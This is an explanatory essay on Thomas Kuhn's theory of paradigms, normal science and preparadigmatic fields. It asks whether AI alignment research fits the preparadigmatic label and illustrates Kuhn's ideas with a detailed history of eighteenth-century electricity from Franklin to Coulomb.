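# Kuhn's account of preparadigmatic science and whether AI alignment fits it

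## Kuhn's stages of science and the claim about alignment

AI alignment is a young field, and many of its researchers call it "preparadigmatic". The word comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn used it for the early stage of a science, when several schools compete over its foundations and no achievement has yet united them. Whether it fits alignment depends on what he claimed about that stage and the later ones, and people who use the word do not always mean what he meant.

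Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than their overseers. It is part of AI safety, the wider field that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that alignment concerns motives, as opposed to knowledge or morality. An aligned system could be too incompetent to do what its user wants, and a system aligned with a scammer could run his phishing campaign. Systems more capable than their overseers are the hard case, because present methods depend on people's ability to supervise what a system does. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led a team on this problem at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that humans will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem is left. Adrià Garriga-Alonso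 quit his AI safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that he considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

Researchers disagree even about what alignment means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) treats alignment as a relation between what is aligned and what it is aligned to, and finds that writers specify both differently. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes two uses of "misalignment". Some people use it only for departures from a target, such as a developer's intention, while others also use it for behaviour that merely turns out to do harm.

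People who call the field preparadigmatic mostly mean this sort of disagreement. In *Pre-paradigmatic*, Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of goal-directed agents, says the term usually means that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress, though they roughly agree on which phenomena and problems need explaining. Standards of evidence are also unsettled. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses a series of posts in which Nora Ammann asks what should count as evidence in alignment and how to measure progress.

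The term "pre-paradigmatic" is often also used as a prediction. *Disagreements about alignment*, a forum post, points out that it suggests a clear paradigm will exist at some point. Kuhn gives little support for that. He left open which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm at all, and he found it surprising that early divergences between schools ever largely disappear. Current usage may differ from his partly because people take the term from second-hand sources. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*, for instance, takes its definition from an American Psychological Association dictionary.

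### From rival schools to normal science

In Kuhn's account, a science begins with rival schools. One of them produces an achievement that most of the next generation takes as its model, and the older schools fade. Researchers then extend that achievement in ever finer detail, which Kuhn calls normal science. Sooner or later they find results that nobody working from the model expected. Most of these anomalies do no harm, but a persistent one can destroy confidence in the model and bring on a crisis. Some crises end in a revolution, when a new model replaces the old one and normal science starts again under the new model. A field can go through crisis and revolution many times, though it leaves the stage of rival schools only once.

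Kuhn calls the winning achievement a "paradigm", though he also used the word for everything a scientific community shares and later gave the two senses separate names. In *The Route to Normal Science*, an early chapter of the book, he gives two characteristics of such an achievement. It is unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from competing ways of doing the work, and open-ended enough to leave them all sorts of problems to solve. His examples are mostly books, including Ptolemy's *Almagest*, Newton's *Principia* and Lyell's *Geology*.

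A paradigm needs open problems, because a theory that settled everything would leave its followers with nothing to do. Kuhn mentions in *The Response to Crisis* that this more or less happened to geometric optics, which seemed to resolve all its problems, stopped yielding research and became a tool for engineers. A paradigm that can sustain research starts out as a promise of later success. It does better than its competitors on a few problems that scientists in the field already regard as acute, though it may solve none of them completely. Kuhn compares it with a judicial decision in the common law, which later courts apply and make more specific as new conditions arise.

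Accepting a paradigm changes a group as well as its theory. Some members of the older schools convert, and the profession ignores the work of those who don't. Textbooks now cover the foundations, so researchers can start where the textbooks stop and write short articles for colleagues who know the same material. Specialist journals, societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum have usually come with a group's first paradigm. Kuhn exempts medicine, technology and law because they exist mainly to serve an outside need, and he adds that by his own day the trappings of specialisation had become prestigious in themselves. For both reasons, a field like alignment could have its own conferences and journals without having a paradigm.

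What do scientists do all day once they have one? Mostly what Kuhn calls mopping up. In the chapter after *The Route to Normal Science* he sorts the factual side of this work, the observations and experiments, into three kinds:

- Scientists determine more accurately, and in more situations, the facts that the paradigm has shown to be revealing, such as the positions of stars, the boiling points of compounds or the wavelengths of light. Tycho Brahe earned his reputation this way, by the precision and scope of his methods and not by the novelty of anything he discovered.
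- They compare the theory's predictions directly with nature. Opportunities for this are rarer than one might think (Kuhn counted no more than three for Einstein's general theory of relativity), and the apparatus often makes sense only to someone who already accepts the theory. Atwood's machine gave the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law, almost a century after the *Principia*. Without the *Principia*, measurements made with it would have meant nothing.
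- They fill in the paradigm itself, which Kuhn considered the most important of the three. Newton could solve his own problems without knowing the size of the gravitational constant, and nobody built an apparatus to determine it for a century. Quantitative laws belong here too. So do experiments that settle how a theory applies to neighbouring cases: researchers who took heat to be a substance, caloric, had several rival explanations of why a gas warms under compression, and they experimented to choose between them.

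Theoretical work falls into nearly the same classes. Euler, Lagrange and Laplace put some of their best work into improving the match between Newton's theory and the observed motions of celestial bodies.

### What makes a problem a puzzle

Little of this work aims at surprises. The researcher often knows roughly what the answer will be, but not how to reach it. Kuhn therefore calls the problems of normal science puzzles, and in *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* he explains what a problem must have to count as one.

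A puzzle, in Kuhn's sense, has an assured solution. His counterexample is a jigsaw whose pieces are drawn at random from two different boxes. The pieces probably won't fit together, so the jigsaw can't test anyone's skill and isn't a puzzle in the usual sense. A cure for cancer and the design of a lasting peace may also have no solution, so Kuhn doesn't count them as puzzles, however important they are. A shared paradigm gives scientists a criterion for choosing problems they can assume are soluble. When a scientist fails to solve one, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory.

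A puzzle also has rules about what counts as solving it. A child who scatters jigsaw pieces on a table may make a pretty picture, but she has not solved the jigsaw, because its rules require her to use every piece and interlock them without forcing. Kuhn's scientific example is the motion of the moon. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, the theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the earth. Some people proposed changing the inverse square law of gravitation at short distances, but few took the idea seriously. It would have changed the paradigm and defined a new puzzle without solving the old one. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that Newton's law could stand and that the error was in the mathematics used to apply it.

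Aligning a system more capable than its overseers does not yet qualify as a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because researchers cannot assume that a solution exists and have no agreed rules for recognising one. In a September 2026 post quoted in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026), Hubinger said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Narrower problems in the field may well qualify as puzzles.

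### Anomaly, crisis and revolution

An anomaly is a result that violates the expectations researchers have drawn from their paradigm. *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* uses the discovery of X-rays in late 1895 as one example. Wilhelm Roentgen was studying cathode rays when he noticed that a screen some distance from his shielded apparatus glowed during the discharge. Accepted theory did not forbid such radiation, but laboratories across Europe had been using similar equipment on the assumption that it produced none. Lord Kelvin at first took X-rays for an elaborate hoax. At least one other investigator had seen the glow before Roentgen but had not discovered X-rays. Kuhn concludes that an anomaly appears only against the background of a paradigm, to someone who knows precisely what to expect. Researchers without a paradigm can be surprised and confused, but they cannot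 encounter anomalies in his sense.

Scientists usually live with an anomaly until somebody resolves it. Kuhn doubted that there is any general rule for when an anomaly leads to a crisis. It may call into question a basic generalisation of the theory, block an application that matters in practice, as errors in Ptolemy's astronomy hampered the design of calendars before Copernicus, or remain unresolved for too long. More and more of the field's leading scientists then work on it, each adjusts the paradigm a little differently, and they stop agreeing on what the paradigm is. By the early 1770s, when Antoine Lavoisier began his experiments on gases, there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory, the accepted account of burning, as there were chemists working on gases.

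A crisis can end in three ways. Normal methods may solve the problem after all, researchers may set it aside for a later generation with better tools, or a new candidate for paradigm may emerge and start a fight over its acceptance. Kuhn reserves "revolution" for episodes in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces an older one, in whole or in part. Experiment and logic alone cannot decide the fight, because each side relies on its own paradigm when defending it. Kuhn compares this to political revolutions, which change institutions in ways that those institutions prohibit, so for a time no institutions fully govern the society.

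### The preparadigmatic period

Before a field has its first paradigm, all facts seem about equally relevant, so researchers collect whatever is easiest to find, from casual observation and from crafts such as medicine and metallurgy. Kuhn calls the result a morass. The natural histories that Francis Bacon inspired in the seventeenth century contain plenty of information, but they put facts that later proved revealing, such as heating by mixture, alongside facts far too complicated for any theory of the time, such as the warmth of dung heaps, and reports that nobody has since been able to confirm.

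Schools form because no one can interpret such a collection without some prior belief about what is worth attending to. If the facts do not supply that belief, it has to come from a current metaphysics, another science, or personal accident. Each school then treats as central the observations that its own theory explains best, and explains the others with ad hoc additions or leaves them for later. Writers can choose their evidence fairly freely, since there is no standard set of methods or phenomena that everyone feels obliged to use and explain. They also cannot take any common body of belief for granted, so they rebuild the field from its foundations, justify each concept as they introduce it, and address their books as much to the rival schools as to nature. Debates over legitimate methods and problems are frequent and deep, and in Kuhn's view they do more to define the schools than to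 produce agreement.

Kuhn thought rival schools could make real discoveries, so he did not see preparadigmatic science as stagnant. When one school wins, it is usually because its preconceptions led it to concentrate on a special part of an unmanageable pool of information.

A field in crisis can look preparadigmatic from outside, as Kuhn notes in *The Response to Crisis*. But the area of disagreement in a crisis is smaller and more clearly defined, because researchers can point to where their existing paradigm is failing. For example, the leading gas chemists before Lavoisier all believed in phlogiston, though they applied the idea differently. Kuhn also held that once a field has found its first paradigm, it never returns to research without one, because scientists give up a paradigm only by adopting another. Calling alignment preparadigmatic therefore implies that the field has never had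 a shared achievement that served as its paradigm. Someone who thinks it had one that has since broken down should say that the field is in crisis.

Kuhn wrote of the people who studied optics in its preparadigmatic period, before Newton, "Those men were scientists", and argued that any definition excluding the more creative of them would exclude their modern successors too. But he called their combined work "something less than science", and he thought it hard to find a clearer sign that a field has become a science than a paradigm able to guide the whole group. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025), a study of how computer science borrowed Kuhn's vocabulary, interprets him as treating agreement on a single paradigm as a defining condition of science. On his view, if alignment is preparadigmatic, its researchers can still be good scientists, although the field is not yet a science.

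## What Kuhn meant by a paradigm and how he revised it

Kuhn arrived at the idea of a paradigm while trying to explain why natural scientists agree as much as they do. He spent 1958–59 at a research centre where most of his colleagues were social scientists. In the preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he recalls that they often argued over which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists rarely had such arguments, though Kuhn doubted that their answers were any firmer.

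In his last interview, which Kindi quotes in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, Kuhn said that when he tried to write a chapter on normal science, he found himself writing that scientists agreed about axioms and definitions, though he knew as a historian that they never had. They instead shared models, which were particular pieces of successful work, and once he had that idea the book "sort of wrote itself". He also said that "paradigm" had been a perfectly good word until he messed it up by stretching it from the models to everything else that scientists agreed on.

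### The critics

Margaret Masterman, in *The Nature of a Paradigm*, an essay of 1970, counted at least 21 senses of the word in Kuhn's book. (Kuhn, replying to her, put the number at 22.) Her essay appeared in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which grew out of a session on Kuhn's work at a London colloquium in 1965. She sorted the senses into three groups:

- Metaphysical paradigms are sets of beliefs, ways of seeing, or principles that organise perception itself.
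- Sociological paradigms are achievements that a community recognises, and whatever works like a judicial decision or a political institution. Masterman described them as sets of scientific habits.
- Artefact or construct paradigms are things people can use to solve puzzles, such as a textbook, an instrument or an analogy.

Her count is generous. The passages she quotes for "myth" and "analogy" do not contain the word "paradigm", and Kuhn mentions "a set of political institutions" only as a comparison.

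Masterman largely sided with Kuhn. She complained that his philosophical critics had attacked only the metaphysical kind of paradigm without finding out what else he meant. She argued that, for philosophical purposes, a paradigm is an artefact for solving puzzles, and that people can work from one before they have a theory. Kindi reports that Kuhn later accepted this description. If it is right, a field with no general theory could still have a paradigm.

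Dudley Shapere, a philosopher who reviewed the book in 1964, was less friendly. He emphasised the relativist implications of Kuhn's ideas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, and Kindi adds that Shapere found the term "paradigm" mysterious, vague and ambiguous. If a paradigm is anything that scientists share, then saying that they agree because they share one explains little. James B. Conant, the president of Harvard who had introduced Kuhn to the history of science, warned him of this problem before the book came out. In a letter of June 1961, he wrote that readers might dismiss Kuhn as a man who used "paradigm" as "a magic verbal wand to explain everything".

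### The disciplinary matrix

Kuhn answered in a postscript written in 1969 and added to the second edition. He admitted that he had argued in a circle by defining a paradigm as what the members of a community share and a community as the people who share a paradigm. He now wanted to identify the community first and then ask what its members have in common. For a large group such as chemists, people's degrees, professional societies and the journals they read are usually enough to identify the community. For a small one, the investigator has to find out who attends the special conferences, who receives drafts before publication and who cites whom. Kuhn expected these small communities to have perhaps a hundred members and thought a revolution could happen in a group of fewer than 25. A subject may lack a community of its own, as heat did for long periods.

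Kuhn put most of the variety of senses Masterman found down to his own inconsistent style. Newton's laws, for example, appear in the book sometimes as a paradigm, sometimes as part of one and sometimes as "paradigmatic". Once he removed these inconsistencies, two senses remained. The broad sense covers everything a community shares, and he renamed it the disciplinary matrix. The narrow sense is a solved problem that serves as a model, which he called an exemplar. Exemplars are one part of the matrix, and Kuhn describes three others (symbolic generalizations, models and values) without claiming the list is complete.

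Symbolic generalizations are statements that everyone in the group uses without question and can easily put into logical or mathematical form. Examples are f = ma, force equals mass times acceleration, and Ohm's law, I = V/R, which gives the current in a circuit as the voltage divided by the resistance. The group applies its mathematics to these statements. Many of them also partly define their own terms, which affects how people receive them. The Joule–Lenz law, H = RI², gave the heat produced by a current in terms that physicists already understood. Ohm's law could be right only if "current" and "resistance" changed their meanings, which in Kuhn's view is why physicists opposed it so strenuously.

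Models can be literal beliefs about what exists or just useful analogies. Physicists believe that heat is the kinetic energy of a body's parts, but they may treat an electric circuit as if water were flowing steadily through it without believing that it is. Both kinds of model help determine what they will accept as an explanation. A community does not have to agree even on its models. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century shared the tools that came with John Dalton's atomic theory, such as the law of constant proportions, but disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Kuhn says that how much a group has to agree on depends on what the group does.

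Values are standards for judging work, and scientists in different communities often hold the same ones. They want accurate predictions, preferably quantitative, and theories that are simple, consistent and compatible with other accepted theories. People who share a value may still apply it differently. Albert Einstein found the inconsistency of the old quantum theory, the forerunner of quantum mechanics, intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected ordinary research to clear it up. Kuhn thinks a community benefits from such differences because they spread risk. Science would stop if all its members saw a crisis in every anomaly, and there would be few or no revolutions if none of them ever did. He also counts opinions about whether science should be socially useful as values.

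Exemplars are the problems that students solve in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, together with some of the solutions they later find in journals. All physicists start with the same ones, including the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and the orbits of the planets, but their training later diverges. Physicists who study solids and those who study fields both use the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but they share only its more elementary applications. Kuhn therefore thinks that exemplars, more than anything else in the matrix, distinguish one small scientific community from another.

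Kindi notes that Kuhn soon dropped "disciplinary matrix" and rarely used "exemplar" afterwards, writing instead about scientists' language and their "lexicon". She also doubts that the broad sense was a mistake. On her reading, the tradition people build by working from a concrete model is named after that model, so the two senses belong together. That may be how the word's meaning broadened, but the distinction still matters for judging a young field, because its members may share a vocabulary and values long before they have a solved problem that they would all copy.

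### How exemplars teach

Philosophers of science had mostly regarded textbook problems as practice. On that view a student first learns the theory and the rules for applying it, and the problems only make her quicker. Kuhn disagrees. At the start, and for some time after, she learns about nature by doing the problems, because a law means little to someone who cannot yet find the forces, masses and accelerations in a real situation. He calls f = ma a "law-sketch", since its form changes with the problem:

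- A body in free fall: the force is the body's weight, mg, and the acceleration is the second derivative of the distance fallen, s. The law becomes mg = m d²s/dt².
- A simple pendulum, with a bob on a string of length l at an angle θ to the vertical: only the part of the weight that acts along the arc changes the bob's speed, and the acceleration along the arc is l d²θ/dt². The law becomes mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt². The minus sign is there because gravity pulls the bob back towards the vertical.
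- Two masses on springs, with another spring joining them: the student now needs two equations, and the first is m₁ d²s₁/dt² + k₁s₁ = k₂(s₂ − s₁ + d). Here s₁ and s₂ give the positions of the masses, k₁ and k₂ the stiffness of the springs, and d is a constant that depends on the spacing. Each equation contains both positions, so she has to solve the two together.

The formula f = ma does not specify that only part of the pendulum's weight should be used, or that the springs need two equations. Students often report that they read a chapter, understood it perfectly and then could not solve the problems at the end. The difficulty usually disappears when they see that a new problem is like one they have already solved. After enough practice at this, a student sees physical situations as her colleagues do and can write versions of the law that she has never met. Kuhn borrows Michael Polanyi's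 phrase "tacit knowledge" for what she has learned.

Some critics took this to mean that science rests on private intuition. Kuhn replies that the intuitions are shared by a successful group, which has tested them and passes them on by training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends him by noting that people can see two relatives look alike without following any rule, and nobody thinks them irrational for it.

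Researchers extend a science much as students learn it. Kuhn follows one idea through three problems in mechanics. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on a second slope of any steepness. He learned to see this as the same situation as a pendulum with all its mass at a single point. Christiaan Huygens then took on a harder case, a solid pendulum with its mass spread out. He imagined it as many of Galileo's point pendulums bound together, and supposed that the bonds vanished mid-swing. Each point would then rise separately, but their common centre of gravity could rise only to the height from which it had fallen.

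Daniel Bernoulli used Huygens's pendulum to work out how fast water flows from a hole in a tank. In a very short time a little water escapes, and the centre of gravity of all the water, in tank and jet together, sinks slightly. If every particle then moved upward by itself as far as its speed would take it, the centre of gravity would rise by as much as it had sunk, which determines the speed of the jet. In the simplest case, a small hole at depth h in a wide tank, the escaping water has in effect dropped by h. Water moving at speed v could rise to a height of v²/2g, which must equal h, so v = √(2gh).

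All three solutions depend on one law, the principle of vis viva, which physicists of the time stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent." Kuhn considers that sentence almost useless by itself. A physics student today knows every word in it and can solve all three problems by other means, but someone who had never seen the problems would not know what in nature to count as a descent or a potential ascent. Lydia Patton makes a similar point about whole books in Mizrahi's *The Kuhnian Image of Science* (2018). She argues that Newton's *Principia* became a paradigm because readers could learn a new way of doing science from it, and that it could not have been one if it had contained only a theory.

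### Rival schools have paradigms too

The main text of Kuhn's 1962 book suggests that rival schools have no paradigm and that a field matures by getting its first one. But he already concedes in the preface that something much like a paradigm guides each school, and that having a paradigm is not quite enough to make a field mature.

In the postscript Kuhn goes further and says that a field's change to maturity should not be associated with its first paradigm. The members of every scientific community, including rival schools, share the sorts of things he had called a paradigm. A mature field has a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures a clever enough researcher of success. Suppose that a school's founder has explained one striking effect and that the followers all study the explanation. They have an exemplar, but they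 can't do normal science with it if it gives them no way to tell which other effects they should be able to explain next, or what would count as an explanation.

This makes "preparadigmatic" a slightly misleading name, since the period it describes may have several paradigms. It also means that a paradigm held by a single research community within a field does not show that the field is mature. A group may have a famous result, a standard method and a steady supply of students, and each of its rivals may have them too. Kuhn expected some people to take courage from discovering that their own field or school has paradigms, but on his revised view this is little evidence of maturity.

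A mature field can also have several local paradigms. Solid-state physicists and field theorists learn different exemplars, but they share a foundation and study different things. Rival schools, by contrast, study the same thing from incompatible starting points. How the groups in a field are related is therefore a better indication of its maturity than how many local paradigms it has.

### Five tests for a mature field

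This report reconstructs the five tests below from Kuhn's book and its postscript. Kuhn did not list them himself, and someone else might reasonably divide the material differently. Each test can apply to a whole field or to a group within it, and a group may pass a test that its field fails. Partial passes are likely, since Kuhn warns that transitions to maturity have seldom been as sudden or as clear as his outline implies.

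1. One community or rival schools. In a mature field the number of schools has fallen, ordinarily to one. The evidence lies in who trains together, who attends the same meetings and who cites whom. Groups that divide the work between them are not rivals in this sense.

2. Shared exemplars that newcomers learn by solving. It isn't enough that everyone admires the same paper. Newcomers have to work through the solution and then model new ones on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and also sets the standard for judging the answers. When Charles-Augustin de Coulomb produced his law of electrical attraction, for instance, its resemblance to Newton's law of gravitation counted in its favour.

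3. Puzzles with assured solutions and agreed rules. The rules cover measurement as well as theory. Kuhn gives the example of someone who builds an instrument to find the wavelengths of light. It must do more than attach numbers to lines in a spectrum, because its builder has to show from optical theory that those numbers really are wavelengths. Otherwise colleagues may well conclude that he has measured nothing at all.

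4. Foundations that researchers take for granted in print. What matters here is what the papers leave out. If authors keep redefining the basic terms, or defending their methods against the group next door, the field does badly on this test. Open disagreement about a deep question need not count against it, provided that people can do their work without an answer, as the chemists who disagreed about atoms could.

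5. Results that other groups build on. A citation in a list of related work is weak evidence, and so is one that introduces a criticism. The evidence is much stronger when a second group uses the result as a premise, a tool or a model, as Bernoulli did with Huygens's pendulum. It also has to happen regularly. Rival schools make discoveries too, so a field can produce an occasional useful result for outsiders and still be immature.

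## Electricity before and after Franklin

The study of electricity in the eighteenth century is Kuhn's best-documented case of a field acquiring its first paradigm, though he saw a similar pattern in optics before Newton and in heat before Joseph Black. In *The Route to Normal Science* he writes that in the first half of the century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters studying it. Most of them read one another's work, and they all drew on the same general picture of nature as small particles in motion, but their theories had only a family resemblance.

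### Three groups of theories

Anyone could produce electricity by rubbing a glass tube. Chaff jumped to the tube and then bounced off, and an experimenter could draw sparks from the tube with a knuckle. Stephen Gray had recently discovered conduction, the passage of electricity through certain materials. Kuhn groups theories of electricity by which of these effects they treated as basic.

The earliest group started from friction and attraction. They attributed repulsion to some kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction for as long as they could. Their assumptions affected even the record of observations. Almost none of the early catalogues of electrical facts mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed rod, because the bounce seemed to have nothing to do with electricity.

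Other electricians, as they called themselves, took attraction and repulsion to be equally basic, though Kuhn thinks there were remarkably few of them. They too could explain only the simplest effects of conduction.

The third group started from conduction and described electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Others had pictured it as an "effluvium", a kind of vapour given off by non-conductors. The fluid theory made conduction easy to understand but did not explain many of the known attractions and repulsions.

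### The Leyden jar

Several people in the third group thought that if electricity was a fluid, a bottle might hold it, and in the 1740s at least two of them independently invented the Leyden jar. It was a glass bottle of water with a wire running through the cork. The experimenter held it in one hand while a tube or globe of rubbed glass electrified the wire, and if he then touched the wire with his other hand he got a violent shock. *Sparks and Lightning* quotes an early victim who thought he was "done for". The Abbé Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent, entertained the French court by using jars to shock 180 soldiers at once. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring nature at random would ever have found the device.

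Experimenters who thought of electricity as a fluid invented the Leyden jar, but it did not behave as a fluid theory would lead one to expect. It would not charge on a stand of wax or glass, which do not conduct, although a bottle that merely stored fluid should have kept it best there.

Benjamin Franklin, who was working in Philadelphia, explained why in letters that he sent to London from 1747 onwards. Franklin, in *Experiments and Observations on Electricity, Made at Philadelphia in America* (1751), analyses the jar as follows:

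1. Before charging, the inside and the outside of the jar each hold their normal quantity of fluid. Franklin supposes that this quantity is 20.
2. Each stroke of the rubbed tube pushes one unit into the inside and drives one unit out of the outside. After one stroke the quantities are 21 and 19, and after twenty strokes they are 40 and 0. Charging then stops, because nothing remains to drive out. The total is 40 throughout, so a charged jar contains no more fluid than an uncharged one.
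3. The glass is a barrier. The surplus on one side and the equal deficit on the other are very close together, but the fluid cannot pass through the glass to cancel them.
4. The fluid that leaves the outside needs somewhere to go. The experimenter's hand and body, or a wire from the outer coating to the floor, will carry it to the ground. Wax will not, and if no fluid can leave the outside, none can enter the inside.
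5. Any conductor that touches both sides gives the fluid a way round the glass. The surplus rushes from the inside to the outside until both are back at 20, and if the conductor is a person, he feels the shock.

Franklin tested this in several ways. He had a man stand on wax, hold a charged jar and touch its wire. If the jar had emptied its fluid into the man, he would have been electrified afterwards, because the wax would have kept the fluid from escaping. He felt a violent shock but was not left electrified. Franklin also hung a cork on a silk thread between two wires, one from the inside of a charged jar and one from the outside. The cork swung back and forth, carrying fluid from one wire to the other, until the jar was discharged.

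Franklin next tried to find which part of the jar held the charge. He poured the water from a charged jar into another bottle, which gave no shock. When he refilled the first jar with fresh water, it gave a shock. A flat pane of window glass between two sheets of lead also gave a shock, so neither the water nor the shape of the bottle was essential. Franklin concluded that the power to give a shock lay in the glass itself. Later electricians followed his theory to charge a layer of air and got a shock from it. Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, counts this as a confirmation of the theory. The result supports Franklin's account of surplus and deficit, but it also suggests that he was wrong to think glass was special.

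### Two people on wax

Another experiment from 1747 shows the reasoning in its simplest form. Two people, A and B, stand on wax, and C stands on the floor. A rubs a glass tube, and B draws the electricity off the tube with his knuckle. On Franklin's account, the tube takes fluid from A and passes it to B. The wax prevents A from replacing the fluid he lost and B from getting rid of the fluid he gained. C keeps the normal quantity because the floor makes up any shortage and absorbs any excess.

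Franklin called B's state "plus" and A's "minus". If one unit of fluid has moved, A has a charge of −1, B of +1 and C of 0, and the spark between any two people should be stronger the more their charges differ.

| Who touches | Charges | Difference | What Franklin reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | −1 and 0 | 1 | A spark |
| B and C | +1 and 0 | 1 | A spark |
| A and B | −1 and +1 | 2 | A stronger spark |
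| C and either of the others, after A and B have touched | 0 and 0 | 0 | No spark |

If A and B touch each other while A is still rubbing, neither becomes electrified, because the fluid only goes round in a circle.

These results were hard to reconcile with Nollet's view that electrifying a body meant exciting matter already inside it. C gets a spark from both A and B, so both seem to be excited, and it is not obvious why touching each other would end the excitement in both. Franklin's theory explained this by subtracting one charge from the other. But it predicted only which spark would be the strongest, and he had no way to check whether the charges differed by exactly two to one.

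The historian R. W. Home, in *Franklin's Electrical Atmospheres* (1972), points out that Franklin nearly always tested whether a body was electrified by trying to draw a spark from it, whereas most of his predecessors had looked for attraction or repulsion. Home suggests that Franklin's habit may have been the crucial step towards the new theory. It let Franklin work out where the electrical fluid went before he could explain well why electrified bodies attract and repel.

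### Two negative bodies

That account was never fully satisfactory. Franklin put an iron ball on a glass stand and hung a damp cork against it by a silk thread. When he gave the ball a spark, the cork moved away, as he expected of two bodies with a surplus of fluid. He took the spark back and the cork returned. But when he took a second spark from the ball, leaving both with too little fluid, they repelled each other just as strongly as before. He admitted that this surprised him and that nobody had adequately explained it.

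Franklin thought that surplus electrical fluid forms an "atmosphere" around a body, and Home reads him as holding that two bodies repel each other when their atmospheres meet. A body with a deficit of fluid has no atmosphere, so Franklin could not explain why two such bodies also repel each other.

Franz Aepinus, in a book published in St Petersburg in 1759, dropped the atmospheres and let the particles act on each other at a distance. He kept two of Franklin's assumptions, that the fluid repels itself and that it attracts ordinary matter, and added that particles of ordinary matter repel each other. Franklin's numbers, with some modern algebra, show how this helps. Suppose that two bodies are a fixed distance apart and that each force is proportional to the product of the amounts involved. Let q₁ and q₂ be the fluid in the two bodies, and measure their matter, m₁ and m₂, by the fluid each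 normally holds, which is 20. The total repulsion is then

q₁q₂ + m₁m₂ − q₁m₂ − q₂m₁ = (q₁ − m₁)(q₂ − m₂).

- If both bodies hold 20 units of fluid, the repulsions come to 400 + 400 and the attractions to 800. They cancel.
- If both hold 19, the repulsions come to 361 + 400 and the attractions to 760. The bodies repel with a force of 1, although both of them lack fluid.
- If one holds 21 and the other 19, the repulsions come to 399 + 400 and the attractions to 800. The bodies attract with a force of 1.

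The added assumption was needed for ordinary bodies as well as negative ones. Without it, two ordinary bodies would attract each other with a force of 400, and every object in a room would pull electrically on every other. But it required matter to repel matter, and Newton had taught that matter attracts matter.

In the same year Robert Symmer proposed that there are two fluids and that a negative body has a surplus of the second. Two negative bodies then repel each other for the same reason as two positive ones. Electricians disagreed for many years about whether there were one or two fluids, but according to Kuhn they soon concluded that no experiment could decide the question. Whewell also notes that the one-fluid theory can be made to give the same results as the two-fluid theory. Both sides could therefore analyse a Leyden jar in Franklin's way and continue their work.

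### What had changed by 1780

Kuhn writes that at some point between 1740 and 1780, electricians became able for the first time to take the foundations of their field for granted. In the half-century after 1740, they discovered few new kinds of electrical phenomena, but they built far more sensitive detectors of charge and developed the first reliable methods of measuring it. They also began to distinguish the charge on a body from its electric tension, roughly what we now call voltage, and from its capacity, which is the charge it holds for a given tension. In modern notation, these three quantities are related by Q = CV.

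The law of force came later. Several people had tried to measure electrical attraction with an ordinary pan balance and found no simple or consistent rule. One reason is that the parts of a large body lie at different distances from whatever it attracts, so the total force depends on the shapes of both objects. In 1785, Coulomb used special apparatus to measure the force between charged bodies small enough to treat as points. He found that it falls off with the square of the distance, so that F is proportional to q₁q₂/r². In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn says the result surprised no one and several of Coulomb's contemporaries had predicted it. Joseph Priestley, for one, had inferred an inverse-square law in 1767 from experiments with an electrified cup.

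Kuhn also thinks electricians increasingly wrote articles for each other and fewer books for the learned public, but the two practices overlapped. William Watson and John Canton were already publishing on electricity in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in the 1740s and 1750s, and Priestley and Giambatista Beccaria were still writing books on it in the 1760s and 1770s.

Franklin's memoirs contain the most vivid evidence that a school disappeared. He wrote that Nollet "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil. Franklin had won a long argument with Nollet and was hardly a neutral witness. Nollet attacked Franklin's theory in a 1753 book, and in 1759 the *Gentleman's Magazine* in London was still reporting Nollet's dispute with Jean-Baptiste LeRoy, a follower of Franklin in Paris.

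### How far Franklin united the field

Later historians give Franklin a smaller part than Kuhn did. Home's *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002) says that Franklin's ideas still look important, but as one stage in a long evolution rather than a revolution. Kuhn could accept part of this, because he did not count a field's first paradigm as a revolution and he allowed forty years for the change. It is harder for his account to accommodate the theory's continued evolution. If the theory changed as much after Franklin as before him, there is little reason to single out Franklin's version as the paradigm.

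*Franklin's Electrical Atmospheres* describes how Franklin's theory changed a good deal as his own supporters reinterpreted it. Ebenezer Kinnersley told Franklin that, by an established law, quantities of electrical fluid with different densities attract each other. Franklin replied that this was "not well founded, or else not well expressed". Beccaria defended the theory so well that Franklin gave up his plan to answer Nollet. But Beccaria held that every electrical effect comes from fluid passing from a body that has more of it to one that has less, and in 1758 he explained attraction by the pressure of the surrounding air. Home thinks this closely resembles the theories of electricians before Franklin, particularly Francis Hauksbee.

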